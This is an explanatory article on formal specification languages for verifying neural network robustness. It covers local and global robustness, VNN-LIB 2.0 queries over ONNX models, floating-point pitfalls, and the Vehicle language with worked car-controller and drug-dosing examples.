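# Formal specification languages for verifying the robustness of neural networks and language-model systems

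## What does it mean to prove that a learned system is robust?

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. It starts from a specification, which states which inputs a system must handle and what must be true of its outputs. A formal specification language is a notation for writing specifications exactly enough for a program to work on them. That program, called a verifier, tries to prove that the stated property holds for every allowed input, or to find an input that breaks it. Researchers most often verify robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output.

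Concern about robustness grew out of a weakness in trained classifiers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that changes to the input too faint to see or hear can flip the answers of a great many networks. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. They can matter outside the laboratory. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) points to work in which light vandalism of a stop sign could make a self-driving car miss it.

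### Networks as functions

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, built from layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Its output is the next layer's input. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function, even if it is hard to understand.

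A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It usually computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For a picture, the input is a list of the brightness of each pixel. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. For text, the model first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.

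A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a response, it draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of each token's probability given the prompt and all the tokens before it (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *BEAVER*).

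### Why robustness became the usual property

A proof that a sorting program is correct compares the program with a definition of sorting. No such definition exists for recognising animals, since nobody can write a formula for "this is a cat". Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could write one would probably not need a neural network.

Robustness avoids the difficulty because it can be specified without defining a cat. It requires the network to give the same answer for a picture and all nearby pictures, whatever that answer is. Stating this requirement takes only a measure of distance and a comparison of two outputs, so the same formula works for digits, traffic signs and malware.

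The drawback is that this property covers stability but not correctness. A network that labels a picture of a cat as a cupboard, and gives every nearby picture the same label, is robust at that picture. Brau and colleagues therefore measure robust accuracy, the probability that a classifier is both right about an input and robust there.

Engineers can write richer requirements when the inputs have a physical meaning. One much-studied network helps aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each manoeuvre and recommending the one with the lowest score. Engineers can require, for instance, that the score for doing nothing stay below 1,500 whenever a slow intruder is more than 55,947 feet away from a fast aircraft. But an aviation expert has to write that rule, and may still miss cases. Some researchers in the field, including Albarghouthi, argue that writing the specification is harder than verifying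 it.

### Local robustness

A specification has two parts, a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs. In the notation of *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), these are Φ and Ψ, and a network N satisfies the pair if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that meets Φ. Local robustness fills in the two parts as follows. Fix an input x, the centre, and a distance ε. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer. Then f is locally robust at x if

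for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The perturbation set is the set of inputs x′ that the formula covers. A counterexample is an allowed input for which the property fails, here an x′ within distance ε that receives a different answer. Formats such as VNN-LIB express such statements in a form that a verifier can read.

The formula requires a choice of distance, usually the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any single coordinate. With ε = 0.1, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image may independently become up to 0.1 brighter or darker at the same time, so the perturbation set is a box around the image. The box contains a slight overall brightening and every faint pattern of speckles. It excludes a single dark blot, which changes at least one pixel by more than 0.1. A small rotation can fall outside the box for the same reason, although a person would see the same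 digit.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

Y = 0.3 − ReLU(X0 − X1) − ReLU(X1 − X0)

A positive Y means class A, and anything else means class B. At the centre (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs receive zero, so Y = 0.3 and the class is A.

One ReLU returns the difference between the two inputs and the other returns zero, whichever input is larger. The formula therefore simplifies to Y = 0.3 − |X0 − X1|, so robustness depends on how far apart the inputs can get.

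If ε = 0.1 under the maximum norm, both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so they differ by at most 0.2, and Y is at least 0.1. The answer is therefore A on the whole square. This argument proves the result for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

At ε = 0.2 the property fails, and the point (0.7, 0.3) is a counterexample. It is allowed because each coordinate has moved by exactly 0.2, but the inputs now differ by 0.4 and Y = −0.1.

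For any ε, the inputs can differ by at most 2ε, so the lowest value of Y is 0.3 − 2ε. This is positive exactly when ε is below 0.15. At ε = 0.15, the corner (0.65, 0.35) gives Y = 0, which does not count as class A.

The limit depends on how distance is measured. It would be 0.3 if ε bounded the sum of the two changes, and about 0.21 if ε bounded the straight-line distance. A radius of 0.2 is therefore safe under both of those measures but unsafe under the maximum norm.

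### Global robustness and limits on the rate of change

Local robustness at (0.5, 0.5) gives no information about inputs elsewhere. Global robustness covers a whole region because it lets both of the inputs being compared vary. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which any two inputs from the region that lie within ε of each other must produce outputs within δ of each other. The example network meets this requirement everywhere with δ = 2ε.

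The requirement concerns the size of the output because requiring the same *class* for every pair of close inputs would rule out nearly every classifier. In the example, (0.64, 0.35) gives Y = 0.01 and class A, while (0.66, 0.35) gives Y = −0.01 and class B. Points on opposite sides of the border between classes can be arbitrarily close, so the stricter requirement fails for every positive ε. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), only very artificial functions avoid this problem, since a strip of width ε would have to separate the classes.

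A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. In the example, L = 2, and dividing the output at the centre by L gives 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, the exact limit found above. Brau and colleagues give a similar rule for a classifier with several scores: under the maximum norm, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by 2L, is a safe radius. The factor of 2 is there because the highest score may fall while the other rises. Once L is known, computing a safe radius for an input takes a single run of the network.

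Finding a good L is the hard part. One method that takes little compute multiplies the bounds of the separate layers. In the example, the first layer can double a change and the last layer can double it again, which gives L = 4 and a radius of 0.075. That radius is safe but half the true one. On large networks the product is typically far too high, so the designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks constrain the layers from the start and train for large margins.

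### Testing, proof and the verifier's answers

Testing runs the network on only some inputs. If ε is 0.16 in the example, just past the limit, the failing inputs occupy two triangles in opposite corners of the square, which together make up 1/256 of its area. A test of 100 random points will miss both triangles about two times in three.

A cleverer tester would go straight to the corners, and attack algorithms search for weak points in a similar way. But failing to find a weak point doesn't prove that none exists. Brau and colleagues describe a long run of defences that withstood the attacks of their day and were then broken by better attacks. Testing every point is also infeasible. The box around an MNIST image has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236, and for a general network the worst point need not lie at a corner. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, the international standard on formal methods for assessing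 the robustness of neural networks, also distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which statistical analysis can do, from proving it, which requires some form of formal analysis.

A verifier takes a query, which is a specification reduced to constraints on numbers, and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its class. The layer-by-layer Lipschitz method is sound but incomplete. In the example, it can certify robustness only up to ε = 0.075, so it returns "unknown" for ε = 0.1, although the property is true. Some incomplete methods also raise false alarms, returning a counterexample that does not actually violate the property. Running the network on that input reveals the error.

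A certificate can do without completeness but not soundness. The scoring rules of the field's annual competition reflect this. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Completeness is hard to achieve because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

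A sound proof may not hold exactly for the running program, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. At (0.65, 0.35), the example network's output is exactly zero in real arithmetic, but double-precision arithmetic returns about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the rule had counted zero as class A, the program would have put this point in a different class from the one proved.

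### Deterministic bounds and statistical certificates

The hand proof above gives a deterministic bound. Y is certain to be at least 0.1 throughout the square because the proof does not rely on sampling. A statistical certificate uses random samples to bound the probability of a behaviour, and the bound holds with a stated confidence. If 100 random inputs all pass at ε = 0.16, then we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3 percent of the inputs in the square fail. That conclusion is correct, but about 0.4 percent of the inputs do fail, so the network is not locally robust at that distance.

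Whether such a certificate is good enough depends on where the changes come from. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability, as aviation does, and use sampling to check that systems meet it. Their method needs no access to a model's weights. On collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1 percent of the exact failure rates and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. But the method assumes that the network's scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, which is not always true. It also models random faults and deliberately leaves out attackers. That seems reasonable for sensor noise, but a low failure probability would not protect against an attacker, who would deliberately look for the inputs that make the network fail.

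Randomized smoothing uses sampling to support a claim about every nearby input. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. The resulting certificate gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the vote, up to some failure probability. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that the user chooses this probability. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, not to a single run of the original network.

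Language models introduce chance in another way, because the same prompt can produce different responses. A requirement that "the answer" stay the same no longer has a clear meaning, so it is natural to bound the probability that a response has some property. Wadhwa and colleagues still get a deterministic bound by adding up the model's probabilities for the responses examined so far. If responses with a total probability of 0.7 satisfy the property and responses with a total of 0.1 violate it, the true probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9, whatever the unexamined responses are.

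## How is a robustness property written so that a verifier can read it?

A verifier for neural networks usually takes two files, one containing the trained network in ONNX format and the other containing the query in a language called VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) described the first version of VNN-LIB in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. They wanted researchers to use it to exchange test problems and compare verifiers, and they borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for logical formulas in a large family of general-purpose solvers.

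A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate file, unlike an SMT-LIB file, which contains the whole problem. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, defend this design because it lets a verifier work on the same file that engineers deploy rather than a translation. The drawback is that the query's meaning is exact only if the network file's meaning is also exact.

### The network file

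An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file stores a network's trained weights and a loop-free graph of its operations. Each node applies one operator, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, to one or more tensors and produces new ones. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list or a table.

The example network from the previous section, Y = 0.3 − ReLU(X0 − X1) − ReLU(X1 − X0), needs four nodes. The first multiplies the input by a matrix to get the pair (X0 − X1, X1 − X0). The second applies ReLU to both numbers, the third adds the results and reverses the sign, and the fourth adds 0.3.

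*The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a higher-level verification tool, counts 193 ONNX operators. The operators have numbered versions, and each ONNX file lists the versions it uses. The ONNX specification describes in English what a model computes but deliberately leaves open how to run it, so a program may interpret the graph, compile it or execute it on special hardware. Two programs that follow the specification can therefore add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results because of rounding.

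### A query describes a counterexample

The claim to prove is that Y is positive whenever both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A single exception would refute it, and a VNN-LIB query lists the conditions that such an exception would have to meet:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.4) (<= X[0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.4) (<= X[1] 0.6)))
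(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

A complete file starts with one more line, which contains the keyword `vnnlib-version` and the number 2.0, so that tools can detect incompatible files.

The first line of the listing declares a network named f. The user specifies which ONNX file f refers to when starting the verifier. The next two lines declare the input, a list of two numbers called X, and the output, a list of one number called Y. The numeric type `real` here means exact real numbers.

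Each assertion is a condition with the operator written before its operands, so `(<= X[0] 0.6)` means X0 ≤ 0.6. Indices start at zero. The first two assertions describe the square around (0.5, 0.5). The last one negates the desired property. Class A requires a positive Y, so an input that violates the property has Y ≤ 0.

If no input meets all the conditions at once, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. This query is unsatisfiable because Y is at least 0.1 on the whole square. Changing the bounds to 0.3 and 0.7 encodes the property for ε = 0.2. The new query is satisfiable, and the verifier can return X = (0.7, 0.3) as a counterexample.

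A classifier with more classes needs a longer last assertion. Robustness fails for a picture of a 7 if any of the nine other digits scores at least as high as 7, so the assertion joins nine comparisons with `or`. The box around an MNIST image adds 1,568 inequalities, two for each pixel.

Mistakes are easy to make because the query states the violation instead of the property. If an author writes the property itself, `(> Y[0] 0.0)`, in the last line, the verifier reports "satisfiable" and may return (0.5, 0.5), a point where the network works correctly. Swapping 0.4 and 0.6 is more dangerous. No number is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network, and the result looks exactly like a proof of robustness.

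### Four faults in version 1.0

A query in version 1.0 contained essentially only assertions about variables with names like X_0 and Y_0. Roy and colleagues find four faults in this format.

It had no formal syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages. The paper by Demarchi and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. One of its two ways of naming a tensor element is to give each element a single number. The text describes the numbering as row-major, running along each row in turn, but the formula beside it runs down the columns. On a 28 × 28 picture, the pixel in row 0, column 1 is number 1 in row-major order but number 28 under the formula. In row-major order, 28 is the first pixel of the next row, so two programmers following the same page could constrain different pixels.

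Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express global robustness, which compares two runs of the same network. Researchers worked around this by merging several networks into one ONNX file before verification. But the merged file is not the one engineers deploy, and the verifier can no longer reuse results from one copy when analyzing another.

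The third fault was the lack of numeric types. An author could not record whether a query was about exact real numbers or floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that networks use.

Finally, version 1.0 had no semantics, meaning no exact rule for translating the text of a query into a mathematical problem. Even the constraints on the output could be read in two ways. For Demarchi and colleagues, they describe the safe zone, but in the annual competition, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a specification defines a counterexample. For example, a query might constrain a cruise-control network's suggested acceleration to between −3 and 1. Success would mean that the acceleration always stays in that range under the first reading, and that it never enters it under the second. People in the field knew which convention applied, but without a written rule nobody could prove that a verifier,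 or a program that generates or simplifies queries, was correct.

### What version 2.0 adds

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, and its developers supply free parsers for several programming languages, so verifier teams no longer need to write their own. Daggitt reports that these parsers ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

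A network declaration describes only the network's interface. The names X and Y need not match the names in the ONNX file, because the verifier pairs inputs and outputs by their order. Re-exporting a network often changes its internal names, but engineers can keep the same query.

A query may declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. This makes global robustness expressible. In the example network, if two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the outputs differ by at most 0.2. The query for this claim describes a pair of inputs that would break it:

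```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.1) (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.1)))
(assert (and (<= (- X[1] U[1]) 0.1) (<= (- U[1] X[1]) 0.1)))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.2) (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.2)))
```

The language has no absolute value, so each distance needs two comparisons. The line `(equal-to f)` means that g is the same network as f. Both names must refer to the same file, not just to files that compute the same function. A verifier can then reuse for g any bounds it has found for f.

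The related declaration `isomorphic-to` covers two networks with the same graph but different weights. An engineer can use it to prove that a network's outputs have barely changed after retraining the network or storing its weights at lower precision to save memory.

With `declare-hidden`, a query can also refer to values inside the network. In the example, an author could name the ReLU node's two outputs H and ask for an input that makes both positive. The query would be unsatisfiable, since X0 − X1 and X1 − X0 cannot both be positive. The layer-by-layer Lipschitz calculation in the previous section did not account for this, so it gave 4 instead of 2. A hidden declaration has to use the value's name in the ONNX file, so re-exporting the network can break such a query.

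Typing rules catch some errors before verification starts. An index must lie within the declared shape, so the parser rejects `X[2]` in the example. Both sides of a comparison must have the same numeric type, and the standard never converts types automatically, even where doing so would be harmless. A specification author therefore cannot directly compare a 32-bit output with a 16-bit one, which makes some comparisons between a network and its compressed copy awkward. A comparison between two constants, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, is also invalid because only variables carry a type.

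Once every declared input has a value, the networks determine the hidden values and outputs, and the assertions can be evaluated. A query is satisfiable if some choice of input values makes all the assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

Few verifiers support everything in the new language. The standard therefore defines a command for verifiers to report their capabilities, and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports so users can look up which verifiers accept a given kind of query. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 query. The verifiers handled most of these and fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

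### Network theories

The semantics relies on the phrase "let the networks determine the outputs", and ONNX has no formal definition of what a network computes. Even if it had one, each new release could change it. Roy and colleagues solve the problem by making the meaning of the network a parameter of the language. They call this parameter a network theory. It is a list of what a model format must supply before a query about its models makes sense:

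- the numeric types, and the set of numbers that each type covers
- what counts as a tensor, as a model and as a reference to a value inside a model
- rules for deciding whether a model has a given type and whether two models are isomorphic
- the mathematical function that a model computes for each of its values
- the meaning of addition, multiplication and comparison for each type

The VNN-LIB standard defines everything else in terms of this list. For instance, to evaluate `(<= Y[0] 0.0)`, one takes the value of Y from the theory's function for the model and then applies the theory's version of ≤. If a future ONNX release adds a new floating-point type, only the theory needs updating. The definition doesn't depend on ONNX, so a theory for another format would work equally well.

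The verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file, because the query does not specify it. If a query comes with several network files that use different versions, the verifier should stop with an error.

This device gives a VNN-LIB query one exact meaning for each network theory, but no complete theory of ONNX exists yet. The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of the format for safety-related systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) called the group's work embryonic, and Roy and colleagues note that the group had announced no release date by 2026.

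The *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* repository contains formal definitions of some of the operators, including addition and sigmoid. Each operator has an abstract mathematical definition, a concrete implementation, and a proof that the implementation matches the definition. The implementation can be translated into C automatically. Critical Software, one of the companies in the group, reports in *Dependable AI* that a second project has done similar work for whole ONNX graphs.

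### Real numbers and floating point

When an author declares a variable as `float32` or `float64`, the property applies to the network as it runs, with rounding. The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the program will run in floating point. Roy and colleagues included `real` because many existing verifiers reason this way, and excluding them all would have been unhelpful. The standard accepts their answers only if the author has explicitly allowed for the error.

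Roy and colleagues show how to build a second theory from any theory of a model format. The second theory has a single numeric type, `real`, and a real-number function for each model. It checks only the shapes in the network file, not the numeric types. A query cannot mix `real` with other numeric types.

The declared number type can change the answer to a query. The table shows this for the example network at ε = 0.15, where both inputs lie between 0.35 and 0.65, with each constant rounded to the nearest number of the declared type. It lists the lowest output on the input square and the answers to two queries, one for a negative Y and the other for a Y of zero or less.

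| Declared type | Lowest value of Y | Query with Y < 0 | Query with Y ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `real` | 0 | unsatisfiable | satisfiable |
| `float64` | about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | satisfiable | satisfiable |
| `float32` | about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable |

The first query shows that a proof over `real` may not hold for the running program. Over the real numbers, a verifier can correctly prove that Y is never negative. In double precision, the point (0.65, 0.35) gives a negative Y, so the running program violates the proved property. In single precision, rounding has the opposite effect, and the network assigns class A on the whole square even though exact arithmetic has an exception at the corner.

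Such errors matter only near the limit. At ε = 0.1 the lowest Y is 0.1, and rounding errors in this small network are far smaller. An author can add a margin by asking for an input with Y ≤ 0.001. "Unsatisfiable" then means that Y is always above 0.001 in exact arithmetic. To guarantee that the property holds for the program, someone must also prove that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001. The margin needed is harder to judge in a large network, where many rounding errors accumulate, and the verifier may also round in its own calculations.

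The same gap makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is genuine. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the relaxed one. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX files. If this output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a verifier that reported a proof.

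These rules make the verdicts repeatable, but they also make them depend on how one program rounds. Suppose the double-precision version of the example appeared in the competition, and one verifier proved over the real numbers that Y is never negative. If another verifier submitted the corner (0.65, 0.35) as a counterexample, the first would lose 150 points even though its proof was correct. That seems right if the aim is to certify software, since the program does return a negative number there.

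### What the Agda version assures

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language whose type checker can check mathematical proofs. They published a fixed copy, *VNNLIB 2.0*, on 28 April 2026. Agda normally accepts a function only if it covers every possible case, so defining the semantics as a function on well-typed queries guards against problems that prose definitions often hide, such as a valid query that has no meaning or a rule that contradicts the grammar.

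The Agda version gives researchers a precise statement that they could try to prove about a verifier, or about a program that checks a verifier's proofs, but it does not show that any verifier is correct. The C++ parser is a separate program and could still contain errors. Since the network theory is a parameter, the formalisation also does not establish whether a given theory matches the software that runs the network. Nor can it detect when an author has specified the wrong property, because the query with 0.4 and 0.6 swapped is still well typed and has a clear meaning.

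### What a query cannot express

Every VNN-LIB query has the form "is there an input such that these conditions hold?" Users cannot write "for every" or "there exists" themselves, or introduce their own variables. In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) attribute this restriction to the verifiers, most of which compute bounds on a network's values directly from bounds on its inputs.

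Suppose a user wants to cover only changes that brighten or darken both inputs of the example network equally. The natural way to write this is to set X0 = 0.5 + b and X1 = 0.5 + b, where b is the change in brightness. VNN-LIB doesn't allow an extra variable like b, so the user has to eliminate it by hand and write `(== X[0] X[1])` instead. This is easy for two inputs, but with hundreds of pixels and a more complicated change, it requires solving a large system of equations, and the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. Higher-level languages such as Vehicle eliminate these variables automatically.

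Some changes cannot be eliminated. Rotating a picture, for example, involves sines and cosines of the angle, but VNN-LIB's arithmetic has only addition, subtraction and multiplication. In version 2.0, an author could work around this by putting the rotation into a second ONNX file, declaring it as another network, and requiring its output to equal the classifier's input. A verifier may not be able to settle the resulting query, however.

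Even Vehicle cannot handle statements that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", because neither VNN-LIB nor the verifiers support them. One example is the claim that for every position of an intruding aircraft there is some manoeuvre that the network scores as safe, if the manoeuvre is an input that can vary continuously. Disproving this claim requires finding a position at which every manoeuvre is bad, but a query can only search for one bad combination of position and manoeuvre.

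A query cannot refer to a dataset, so measuring robust accuracy on 10,000 test images takes a separate query for each image and a program outside the language to count the results.

VNN-LIB also cannot express probabilities over inputs. At ε = 0.16, about 0.4 percent of the square around (0.5, 0.5) fails, and the query is satisfiable, just as it would be if half the square failed. An author who would accept a failure rate of 1 percent cannot specify that. A query can limit a probability that the network computes, such as the one a language model assigns to the next token, because that probability is an output. But VNN-LIB has no notation for randomly sampling a token, or for the loop that repeats the sampling to produce a whole response.

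Text is the hardest input to specify. VNN-LIB has only numeric types, so a program outside the query must first convert a sentence into token numbers or embeddings. A range of token numbers is useless as a perturbation set because neighbouring numbers can represent unrelated words. An author could list the permitted replacements for a word, joined with `or`, but would have to get the list from somewhere else. VNN-LIB's numeric comparisons cannot define when two sentences mean the same thing.

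## What can higher-level specification languages say that a query cannot?

A query constrains the numbers that enter and leave a network, but the requirement behind it usually concerns something else, such as a car, a patient or a loan applicant. Higher-level specification languages let engineers write the requirement in those terms and have a compiler translate it into a query. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes two major attempts to design such a language, Vehicle and CAISAR.

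### A rule in metres and a constraint on numbers

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues study a simulated car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, with positive readings on one side and negative on the other. A small neural network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, the output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.

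The network does not take metres as input. Networks train best on normalised inputs, so the surrounding software maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. A reading of 2 metres reaches the network as 0.75. Since a verifier works on the network alone, its constraints must use the normalised numbers. In VNN-LIB notation, an input that breaks the rule's upper limit satisfies these assertions:

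```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.09375) (<= X[0] 0.90625)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.09375) (<= X[1] 0.90625)))
(assert (>= (- (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) Y[0]) (* 8.0 X[1])) 5.25))
```

The numbers 0.09375 and 0.90625 are −3.25 and 3.25 metres after normalisation. Multiplying by 8 and subtracting 4 undoes the normalisation, so twice the current reading minus the previous one is 16·X0 − 8·X1 − 4. Moving the constant 4 to the other side of the inequality changes the limit from 1.25 to 5.25. Another query covers the lower limit.

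The embedding gap is the difference between a requirement stated in real-world terms and the numerical constraint that is verified. Here the two differ only by a little arithmetic, but that is enough to hide mistakes. If an engineer forgot to normalise and entered −3.25 and 3.25 as the input limits, the query would cover readings from −30 to 22 metres, and its output condition would be wrong too. The collision-avoidance rule that a score must stay below 1,500 has the same problem. With the scaling constants in *The CAISAR Platform*, the limit on the network's raw output is about 3.991, which means nothing to an aviation expert.

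The gap is wider for inputs that are not measurements, such as yes-or-no answers. Suppose a network receives "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Engineers usually let the verifier consider the whole interval from 0 to 1, because allowing only the two values splits the query into cases and slows verification. A proof over the interval covers both real inputs, but the verifier may also return a counterexample such as 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

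Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof of a whole system into three claims:

- The network satisfies the constraint on normalised numbers.
- Any network that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the rule in metres, once the software normalises its inputs.
- Any controller that satisfies the rule in metres keeps the car on the road.

Verifiers can prove the claim about the network, and general theorem provers are good at proving the claim about the road. Neither kind of tool is well suited to proving the claim that connects them, and Vehicle automates that step.

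### The wind controller in Vehicle

Vehicle is a typed functional language. A specification consists mainly of function definitions, and the types record details such as the dimensions of a tensor. The following listing adapts the car's specification from an earlier draft by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024):

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
now = 0
before = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

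normalise : Readings -> Readings
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

safeInput : Readings -> Bool
safeInput x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

safeOutput : Readings -> Bool
safeOutput x =
  let y = controller (normalise x) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < y + 2 * (x ! now) - (x ! before) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The first line defines `Readings` as a list of two real numbers. The next two lines name the positions in that list, so the author can write `x ! now` for the current reading. The `@network` declaration gives only the controller's type, and the user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler.

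The function `normalise` adds 4 to each reading and divides the sum by 8. `safeInput` is true when both readings lie within 3.25 metres of the centre line. `safeOutput` runs the network on the normalised readings to get `y`, but the comparison on its last line uses the original readings in metres. The `@property` declaration marks the claim to prove, that every safe input leads to a safe output.

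The compiler negates the property and rewrites the readings in terms of the network's inputs, using standard methods for solving linear equations and inequalities. This produces two queries, one for each limit on the output, which the compiler passes to a verifier called Marabou. If Marabou found a counterexample at (0.75, 0.25), Vehicle would report it as readings of 2 and −2 metres.

An author can also declare a `@dataset` or a `@parameter` and supply its value later. A single specification can then cover robustness around 10,000 images for any chosen ε, and the compiler generates the separate queries.

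### From the network to the road

The claim about the whole system is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The wind may become arbitrarily strong. A query about the network cannot express this claim, because the claim covers an unlimited number of steps.

In the model, the car moves at each step by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. Let p be its previous position and q its current one, so that q − p is the last step's velocity plus wind. Before the next step, the controller adds its output c to the velocity and the wind speed changes by some amount w. The car therefore moves by (q − p) + c + w, and its next position is

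q + (q − p) + c + w = (c + 2q − p) + w.

The network's property uses the same combination of c, q and p, but with sensor readings in place of positions, and requires its absolute value to be below 1.25. Each reading may be off by up to 0.25, so using positions instead changes the combination by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Since w is at most 1, the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre line, which is still on the road.

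This step assumes that the car was on the road at its last two positions, because otherwise the two readings might not both lie within 3.25 metres. If the car starts at the centre with no sideways velocity, in still air and with a reading of zero, the argument can be repeated at every step. The limit in the specification is 1.25 metres because that is what remains of the 3 metres after subtracting the wind and the sensor error.

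Daggitt and colleagues wrote this proof in Agda. The exported file, printed in full in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, declares the controller as a postulate, a function that Agda assumes to exist but cannot run. To check the `safe` property, Agda calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result and compares the network files' fingerprints with those it recorded during verification. Retraining the network changes its fingerprint and invalidates the proof. However, Vehicle's manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* warns that Agda can miss a change made during a single session.

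Vehicle can now also export to three other theorem provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves the car's safety in these three and in Agda. Each export took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 60,000 for the parts that handle training and verification. The choice of prover matters because their libraries differ. For instance, Rocq has extensive libraries for calculus, while Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle exports fractions to Agda instead.

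*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) needed that calculus for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. After each dose, the concentration in the blood rises and falls along a curve made of exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle. *Vancomycert* therefore uses a simpler condition that is sufficient for safety: the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause on its own must not exceed the safe limit. For a given patient, that peak is a constant times the dose, so the condition is linear and Marabou can check it. A Rocq proof then shows that the concentration stays within the limit over any number of doses, provided the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak.

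The guarantee applies to a simplified model that represents the body as a single well-mixed volume. The team trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

### Turning a formula into a training signal

A network trained only on data often violates the property its designers want, so Vehicle can also compile a specification into a loss function, which computes a number that training is meant to reduce by gradually adjusting the network's weights. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a logical formula into such a function.

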